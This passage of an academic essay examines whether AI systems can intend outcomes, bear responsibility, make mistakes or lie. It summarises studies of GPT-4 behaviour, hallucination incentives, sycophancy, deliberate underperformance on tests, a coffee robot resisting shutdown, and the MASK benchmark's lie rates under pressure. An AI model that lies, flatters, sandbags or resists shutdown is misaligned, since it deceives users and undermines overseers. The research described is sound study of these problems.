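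The formula gives strange results for groups. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, none thinks his own restraint would save the fish stock, so each gets a low degree of blame for a collapse they caused together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest also assessing the fleet as a single agent, which could have saved the stock, but leave open how to divide its blame among the members.

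### What the agent could influence

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more, although its recommendations cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the viewing only when the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. The paper proposes a definition that gives the opposite answer.

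In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. A refined version applies that guarantee only in some of the possible background conditions, again keeping the set as small as possible. If a customer has already posted her receipt, the letter makes no difference to whether it arrives. Under the refined version, the refund model intentionally causes receipts to arrive from customers who needed the letter, but not from her.

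Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own picture of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome. A chain of causes must also run from the decision through the outcome to something the agent values. The weather model therefore cannot intend rain, however confident its forecast is, because the forecast does not affect the weather. The definition also covers means to an end, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready.

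All this requires knowing what the agent believes and values, which nobody can simply look up for a trained network. So Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition: if we guarantee an outcome in the real environment and the system then behaves differently, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy, however we change its environment, and switches policies only when it gains by switching. If such an agent switches once we guarantee an outcome, its old policy was no longer better than the new one, which is the test in the original definition.

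They first apply the behavioural definition to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters later put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the far right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was close by, so it did intend to get the coin. An observer could easily have missed this difference in ordinary levels, where the coin was at the far right.

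Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in conversations. In one, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but when the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept steering them towards the banana.

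In one much less clear result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both guaranteed that the user would know how to make C-4 and named the explosive, so the test doesn't show which of these changed the answer. A useful control would have the user write that they do *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the refusal would have little to do with what the user already knew.

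Sampling makes these tests harder to interpret, because an answer that changes after one intervention may have changed by chance. An experimenter would need to collect many answers with and without the guarantee and show that they differ more between the two conditions than within each. Ward and colleagues use single exchanges as demonstrations, which illustrate the definition better than they establish what GPT-4 was trying to do.

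### How close to the worst possible driver?

Their definition asks what an agent would do if the world were different. After an accident, investigators may have only a record of what happened and a copy of the software. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for this case. They represent the surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They then compute three probabilities of a collision, which Cano Córdoba writes more simply in his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). $P_{\max}$ is the probability if the car does everything possible to collide, $P_{\min}$ the probability if it does everything possible to avoid colliding, and $P_{\text{ag}}$ the probability with the software it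 actually had. From these they calculate

$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_{\text{ag}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

If the three values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the agency is 0.6 and the quotient is about 0.83. Agency measures how much the car could influence the result, and the quotient measures how close it came to pursuing a collision as effectively as it could.

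Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a car hitting a pedestrian on a slippery crossing while a parked truck blocked the view. They had set a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it, and they required an agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much in those conditions. Since that was too low for a verdict, they varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck, and averaged the results over the original scenario and its variants. The table compares three driving programs.

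| Program | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The calculation for the first program took about five minutes on an ordinary processor, although the simulated street had about 120,000 states. For a real street, investigators would need a correct model of everything relevant, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that investigators will often lack one. The researchers claim only to measure evidence of intention, because they do not know what the software believes. Cano Córdoba points out in the thesis that an agent that acts at random could score highly by chance.

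More seriously, the quotient does not separate intended results from foreseen ones. Anscombe's two men pump the same poisoned water with the same movements, so both get the same quotient for the deaths. A program that speeds because it values punctuality could score as highly as one that is trying to hit people. To distinguish them, an investigator would have to make the collision certain, or impossible, and see whether the program still speeds. The quotient is better suited to choosing which accidents to test this way.

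### Causing harm and knowing better

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines when an AI system is responsible for an outcome without referring to intention. His definition requires control, causation and knowledge. He assumes that current systems have control, treating anything that results from a program's correct operation as under that program's control, so the definition focuses on causation and knowledge.

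Two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither assassin could have prevented the death, so the simple test of what would have happened without the act wrongly implies that neither caused it. Under a better test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each shot passes because it was sufficient by itself. But if the first assassin holds fire, and the victim dies from a second bullet that his shot would have made miss, this test oddly counts holding fire as a cause of the death. Beckers excludes such cases by also requiring that some alternative act would not have caused the outcome through the same chain of events, or through part of it.

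An agent meets Beckers's knowledge condition if it believed that another action would have made the harm less likely, or that the harm was equally likely either way but another action would have made the agent less likely to be its cause. The second option covers cases such as a firing squad. Each of ten marksmen is certain that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives each a degree of blame of zero. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a man who votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install anyway, but they point out that nobody can be quite certain of this in practice.

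Beckers ranks the probability of harm above the probability of causing it because of a case with a bomb and two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. If the assassin turns on the second, the bomb is certain to explode, but the probability that he is a cause of the explosion falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because one of the detonators works only when the second switch is off. If responsibility depended on the probability of *causing* harm, he could avoid responsibility by turning on the second switch. Beckers holds him responsible because he knowingly raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

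Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, and its main part in the refund example is again 0.25. He does not reduce it for the cost of the check, because he treats cost as relevant to blame, which is a further judgement beyond responsibility. If the refund model causes a wrongful refusal and "knows" that an employee's check would have made one less likely, it is responsible in his sense, though that sense is thin. Keshet denies that a model can take an act as its own, and someone who accepts his argument will reject the assumption about control on which the formulas depend.

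### Whose probabilities and values?

The probabilities in these definitions are about what would happen if the agent took one action or another. Neither a language model's next-word probabilities nor a fraud score estimates how likely a customer is to lose money if the system refuses her claim. A network might also represent such consequences internally, but showing this would require separate evidence from inside the network. Ward and colleagues rely partly on a theorem that agents which adapt almost perfectly to changes must have learned an approximate causal model of their surroundings. They call GPT-4 "arguably" such an agent, but also say it is unclear how far language models fit this description. There is good reason to doubt that they fit it well, since rewording a prompt can change a model's answer.

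Utilities raise a similar problem. Suppose we saw the refund model print its letter but did not know what it valued. If the receipt is worth 10 and the noise nothing, the model intended to get the receipt. If the receipt is worth nothing and the noise 8, printing the letter scores 6 and doing nothing scores 0. But if the noise were guaranteed either way, doing nothing would score 8 and printing would still score 6, so the model must have printed the letter to make the noise. The same action fits both descriptions, so an investigator who picks the utilities afterwards can make nearly any effect come out as intended. Only further observations, such as what the model does when the receipt has already arrived, can rule one of them out.

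Even when a person's utilities are known, whether he intended an outcome depends on which variables the causal model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops before it reaches five people only because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, it implies that the person intended his death. The result also depends on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives the action is compared with. In another of their examples, someone rescues one person when he could have rescued two others but would have ruined his new shoes. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended to save a life. If it also contains the better rescue, he intended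 to save his shoes as well.

Critics may worry most that the definitions include too much. Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural definition may cover "a very broad range of systems". If we keep the room at 20 degrees by other means, a thermostat leaves the heating off, so by the standard of the GPT-4 tests it intended to warm the room. Strictly, the definition requires a change of policy, meaning the whole rule that connects situations to actions, and the thermostat's rule has not changed. But GPT-4's weights do not change between prompts either, so Ward and colleagues count any difference in the meaning of its answers as a change of policy. It is hard to see why the thermostat should have to meet a stricter standard.

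Their best reply is that intention comes in degrees, as it does for Dennett. They consider the definition more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, and GPT-4 adapts to far more kinds of change than a thermostat does. This is reasonable, but it means the formula alone can't decide whether a system has intentions.

The definitions handle deviant causes better. When the refund model's long notes crash the payment program and the restart happens to pay a claim, the refund model had given that result no probability. It did not write the notes to bring about the payment, so it did not intend to pay the claim by writing them. Davidson's climber is a harder case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that once his nerves had loosened his grip he had no alternative, and that an act without alternatives is not intended. That is plausible, but whoever writes the causal model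 has to decide that the climber had no alternative, which is close to what philosophers wanted a theory to explain.

### Choice without commitment

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as "choice with commitment", a phrase that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses. Under the primer's account, which follows Bratman here, agents should also keep track of whether their attempts succeed. The formulas represent the choice more easily than the commitment. If the 9.00 and 9.15 trains are equally good, a passenger can settle on the 9.00 without any change in her probabilities or utilities.

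Ward and colleagues' definition of intention can fail to distinguish an agent that commits to a plan from one that keeps replanning. They claim to capture commitment because they assess an agent's choice of policy, and a policy fixes all its later decisions, but replanning every hour is also a policy. For example, one refund model might commit to its Monday plan for the week while another makes a new plan each hour. They might both stop issuing refunds if customers were guaranteed their money anyway, in which case they would have the same intention under this definition. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest reading their quotient as a measure of commitment, but acknowledge that they do not model how agents reconsider over time.

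Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to detect commitment without assuming any goal or utility function. They combine five measures from information theory, all computed from a record of actions and surrounding events:

- how uncertain the action is, given what is happening around the agent;
- how far the agent acts against cues that made the action less likely;
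- how much its past actions reveal about its next one;
- how little any single event reveals about that action;
- how much the events reveal when taken together.

The third measure, which Pandžić and colleagues call memory, stands in for commitment, because an agent that keeps to a plan should leave a pattern in its actions. A program that repeats a fixed list of actions would also score highly on memory, but they don't treat any one measure as sufficient. Someone who picks her next action by throwing a die, for example, scores highly on the first measure, but they say this alone does not make the action intended. They expect agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings to score higher on the last three measures than agents that merely react, but they have not yet tested the measures on any agent.

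### Descriptions of behaviour

The definitions can still help answer some useful questions if they are read only as descriptions of behaviour. The CoinRun experiment showed that one agent would ignore a coin in an unfamiliar place, without settling whether the agent wanted anything. An airline could use the same method on a refund model that rejects claims with missing paperwork. If the model tried to block separate payments to the affected customers, the airline would have a good reason to switch it off, whether or not the behaviour counted as intentional.

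*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition in this way, describing it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The paper then assesses intent at the level of design. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm has a certain structure because somebody wanted it to cause that outcome. This moves the question from the algorithm to the people who built it, and the formulas fit them better. A manager deciding whether an employee should check rejected claims has real alternatives, knows roughly what each would cost, and can find out how often each leads to a wrongful refusal. With the figures from the refund example, choosing to save the cost of the check gives her the same degree of blameworthiness, 0.15, and calculating it doesn't require inventing beliefs or values for her.

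## Can a probabilistic model want to be wrong?

A manager who skips a check to save money accepts that some refusals will be wrong, but she would rather they were right. It is harder to imagine someone wanting to be wrong. A ticket clerk can want to tell a customer something false, such as that the airline never gives refunds. But she can hardly want to be mistaken about refunds herself, because if she picks a wrong answer on purpose, she knows it is wrong and has made no mistake. A doctor may hope that her gloomy prognosis turns out wrong, but she did not choose it in order to be wrong.

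In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". This could be true of someone who hasn't noticed the rain, but she could not sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence contradicts this. A statement can therefore fail to match the facts, as when a clerk is mistaken, or fail to match what the speaker believes, as when a clerk lies. So a model could say something wrong on purpose only if it had something like beliefs for its statements to differ from.

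Language models treat Moore's sentences as odd. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such sentences from 200 simple claims and asked 12 models whether the sentences made sense. Nearly all the models rated them worse than ordinary sentences and better than outright contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the claim aloud from a worksheet, and so not vouching for it, the models accepted the sentences 40 percentage points more often, or 53 points more often if they reasoned first.

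But the models did not apply the rule consistently. When asked what someone could say if she had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, they allowed only "It isn't raining". When asked who might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", they included her. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. A model can therefore learn that sincere speakers say what they believe without having beliefs that its own statements express.

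### Slips on purpose

Turing (1950) answered the objection that machines can never make mistakes. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. According to the objection, the machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately. For example, if asked for 47 × 83, it might type 3,891 instead of 3,901.

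The answer 3,891 is arithmetically wrong but suits the machine's task in the game. If a faulty component made the machine type the correct sum, 3,901, it would fail at the task its programmer set. Turing expected a fault to show up as an unsuitable mistake, such as one no person would make. The machine need not be mistaken about the sum, and the plan to mislead may be entirely its programmer's. Researchers have since reported language models that deliberately underperform on tests.

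Turing thought that the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion can happen when every part works, but only if people attach a meaning to the output and the output is false under that meaning. A machine that draws general conclusions from past cases is bound to reach some false ones, and a language model is a machine of this kind. When an airline's chatbot invents a refund rule, the hardware has usually worked as designed, and the error is one of conclusion.

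Turing suggested that a digital computer could pass for a less exact kind of calculating machine by sampling its answers. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. It would then miss the best of these values, 3.14, 45% of the time without any fault or false belief about π.

Keshet, who denies that language models can take an act as their own, gives the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C. If the reading is wrong, he argues, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. A person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her. But malfunctions and mistakes do not cover every case. A working thermometer in direct sunlight may show 35°C when the air is at 22°C. It correctly shows how warm it has become, and the error is in the conclusion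 drawn by anyone who takes the reading for the air temperature.

A model would need a standard of its own to miss in order to be mistaken in the way the person is. The standard that the chatbot should state the actual refund rules belongs to the airline, whatever happens in the network. Next-word training sets a different standard, matching the training text, which a base model can meet with a false sentence. On function-based accounts of aboutness, a history of training could be enough for a state inside the model to misrepresent something, as a frog's fly detector does when a bee sets it off. But the frog does not want to be wrong. To want that, a model would need a state that represents how things are and a further reason to produce an output that conflicts with it.

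### Six causes of a wrong answer

Suppose an airline gives bereavement refunds only to customers who apply before they fly, but its chatbot tells a customer that she can apply afterwards. This false statement could have any of six causes, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Cause | What happened | What would probably prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky draw | The model gave "before" a probability of 0.9 and "after" 0.1, and the draw picked "after" | Always taking the most probable word |
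| Missing knowledge | The model had never processed this airline's rule and produced a typical one | Putting the rule in the prompt |
| A training target other than truth | Raters had preferred confident answers to "I'm not sure" | Changing what earns reward |
| Agreement with the user | The customer wrote "I can apply afterwards, can't I?" | Asking a neutral question |
| An instruction to deceive | The operator told the chatbot to give customers the wrong deadline | Withdrawing the instruction |
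| A false answer against what the model represents as true | The model represented the rule correctly and stated another, without an instruction to do so | Removing whatever the false answer achieves |

Several causes can work together. A model may lack the rule, and its training may have made "I don't know" unlikely. Training also often makes models agree with users, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that please them. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes as agreeing with or flattering users to gain approval, whether or not the users are right.

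Only the last two causes could involve wanting to say something wrong. When the chatbot agrees with a customer who has the rule wrong, it would also have agreed with one who had it right, so the falsehood contributes nothing to the result. If the model represents the correct rule and agrees anyway, the case belongs in the last row of the table, but the aim may still be approval, with the falsehood as a side effect. When the operator orders the deception, the falsehood matters, though perhaps only to the operator.

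### Why guessing pays

Missing knowledge explains why a model cannot answer correctly, but not why it answers at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the digits as day and month), but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

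Kalai and colleagues first explain why base models would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true. They turn the model into a judge of sentences, which accepts a sentence if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The judge faces an even mixture of valid sentences and random errors. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

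Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of sentences that the judge gets wrong. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that next-word training tends to keep small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the judge gets 10% of birthday sentences wrong, the model will generate false ones at least about 20% of the time. A model can avoid errors only to the extent that it can distinguish true sentences from false ones. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, it can do that only if the facts appeared in its training data.

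We can estimate how often a model lacks such facts with a method that goes back to Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, about a fifth of the birds she sees next will belong to species new to her. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would match the training text very badly.

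Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because developers want high scores on tests that work like school exams. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

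Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is more than zero only if $p$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$, that threshold is 75%.

| Probability that the guess is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
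| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating the confidence threshold in each question. For a threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They argue from incentives and do not test whether the new rules would make models more cautious. Human raters also create pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

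The scoring is enough to produce the false birthdays, even if the model has no wish to be wrong. A student who guesses in an exam hopes to be right, and would write the correct answer if she knew it. If a model that guesses has an aim, it is also to be right.

Her guess may still be insincere in another way. Writing "15 June" without qualification implies that she believes it, although she has almost no confidence in it. A model that did the same would misrepresent its uncertainty, and Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of uncertainty in models' activations. A confident guess can therefore be a kind of bluff, even though the guesser would like the date to be right.

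### What a model holds to be true

To show that a model has bluffed or lied, researchers need evidence of what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
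- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or refund rules.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

A state can meet each requirement to some degree. To illustrate the requirement that a model use the state, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers alter the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably relying on that state.

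No single requirement is enough. Other researchers had trained a probe that identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to 40–60%. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with truth, such as what most people in Western countries believe. Used as a lie detector, such a probe would report a lie whenever a model corrected a popular misconception. Friedman and Duede describe later work that located truth more reliably but found two directions in the activations instead of one, and the second depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. They see no consensus that language models have beliefs.

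In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied models using only their answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in a game who might secretly be the werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet. If a model holds one degree of belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, that number should predict all its answers about her.

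For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $z$ is the degree of belief and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each question. Suppose $z$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0. If $b$ is 1, the model says yes 60% of the time. If $b$ is 10, it says yes about 98% of the time, almost as if it had a rule to act on anything above 50%. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting on a threshold.

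Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence that capable models have something stable that a false statement could contradict, at least on questions with two possible answers. But they measured how well beliefs predict behaviour, which won't satisfy those who want intrinsic aboutness or a state that researchers can locate inside the network.

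*Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a transcript as containing a "knowing falsehood" if the model states something it believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Evidence of belief can include the model having predicted its training text well when it could not have done so without learning the relevant fact. This definition can identify a false answer that contradicts what the model learned, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

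### Lying under pressure

Lying usually requires more than knowingly saying something false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. They wrote more than 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each case, they asked the model about the fact three times neutrally, adding two indirect questions if it was a yes-or-no question. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. Separately, they gave the model a prompt that pressured it to say something false. If its statement contradicted its belief, they counted the statement as a lie.

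Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Of the ten for which they list rates, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These figures don't show how often current models lie. When models didn't lie, they often evaded the question, so none of the ten was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. A second language model sorted the responses, and its labels led to the same verdict as human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

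Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). If the false statements came from ignorance, they should have become rarer as the models learned more. This supports the distinction between missing knowledge and false answers that contradict what a model represents as true.

The test is weaker on intent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in the model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of pressure prompt. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another, it is given facts in private and encouraged to tell the user a different story. A model that finishes someone else's misleading press release resembles a ghostwriter, and it is not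 obvious that the model is asserting anything. A model that tells a customer something its private instructions contradict is much closer to a liar, but in both cases somebody else supplied the reason for the falsehood.

Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually identify when the statement conflicted with what it would otherwise say. But it could have done so from the text of the conversation alone, without any memory of an intention to deceive.

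They also measured how strongly various models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as hiding a product's defect. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model may lie when its preference for honesty is weaker than its other goals. On this account, lying is a means to another end, such as completing the user's task. An experimenter could test this by making sure the audience already believes the falsehood and seeing whether the model still states it.

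### Liars and bullshitters

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, his term for speech produced without concern for how things really are. As *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains, a liar has to keep track of what she takes to be true to conceal it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) that the term applies to chatbots because they are indifferent to truth. If this is right, "lie" and "hallucination" are misleading words for what chatbots do, because a liar cares what is true and a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something.

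Next-word training gives their claim some support, since it does not reward truth as such. *The Polite Liar* extends the point to any process that rewards sounding convincing regardless of accuracy, and uses the phrase "bullshit without bullshitter". But the criticism applies only to some kinds of speech. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion does, so it makes little sense to criticize a chatbot's "I'm sorry" for being indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

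Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track truth as a means to another goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but they have many true beliefs because these are useful. Likewise, a model that represents where cities are can predict travel writing better. The exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize also rewards truth. It gives a point for a true answer and none for a false one, and its only fault is that it scores silence the same as a false answer.

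Behavioural evidence also counts against complete indifference to the truth. Highly capable models in the MASK tests were right about more than 70% of the facts when nobody was pressuring them, and Smolin and Wilder could predict most of strong models' decisions from a single degree of belief. But Frankfurt's bullshitter may know a great deal and tell the truth whenever it suits him, so the test for indifference is whether the truth affects what he says when it doesn't suit him.

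We can test whether a chatbot's answers depend on the facts, as a liar's do. Suppose an operator privately tells a chatbot how many seats are left on a flight and orders it to mislead customers about the number. If it says "plenty" when three are left and "hardly any" when ninety are left, its answers depend on the facts. Now suppose the order is to make customers book quickly, and it says "hardly any" both times. The facts make no difference to that answer, so Frankfurt's term "bullshit" fits better than "lie", even though the chatbot has the right number and contradicts it when ninety seats are left.

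Some of the lies that Ren and colleagues counted may be of this kind. Their prompts often favour a particular claim, and a model might have made the same claim if it had been true. They could test this by adding matching prompts in which the favoured claim is true. If the models made the claim just as readily, they were not aiming at falsehood. Only the order to mislead customers makes falsehood part of the aim, and a chatbot can follow it reliably only if it is right about the seats.

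## If the model only estimates, where are the choices made?

An operator who orders a chatbot to mislead customers has clearly made a choice, but the people who build a fraud-scoring model may feel that they have made none, because the model only estimates and someone else decides how to act on the estimate. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued over the same division of labour between scientists, who made the estimates, and the people who acted on them.

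### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that moral values play a part in a scientist's reasoning about evidence. Many philosophers at the time thought they could affect only choices outside that reasoning, such as which disease to study. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

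Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson, that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The probability that the whole batch is safe may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey, but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both, she serves one badly. Always using the doctor's standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet's decision. She should give them both the same probability and let each decide whether to inoculate.

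Jeffrey admitted that science doesn't look like his proposal, in which scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. Physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey saw great difficulties in the proposal and offered it only as the view his argument seemed to lead to. But a fraud model fits the proposal better than most scientists do, because it outputs only a probability, such as 0.3.

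Rudner had already answered this kind of proposal. A scientist who determines that the probability is 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey replied that she need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but repairs this part of it by distinguishing private from public decisions. With a fraud model, for example, a statistician can privately remain undecided between 0.28 and 0.32, but the department's software needs one number, so at some point somebody has to stop checking and release the model.

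In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) found judgements of this kind much earlier in research, before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts assembled at the paper industry's request used a new classification system and still had to settle cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

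A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because an expert would have recognized the slides from the two higher doses by their liver damage. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error was worse. She gives values only this indirect role. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is not evidence that it is, but the harm a mistake would do is a reason to demand more evidence before calling a growth harmless.

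Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-free science against this line of argument. They argue that anyone who thinks we can know things without being certain of them has difficulty setting a non-arbitrary threshold for evidence, so the difficulty isn't specific to their side. They may be right about when a scientist should say that she knows something. But a welfare office has to decide whether to hold up a payment, and it is hard to see how it could do that sensibly without considering the consequences of each possible mistake.

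### What a threshold costs

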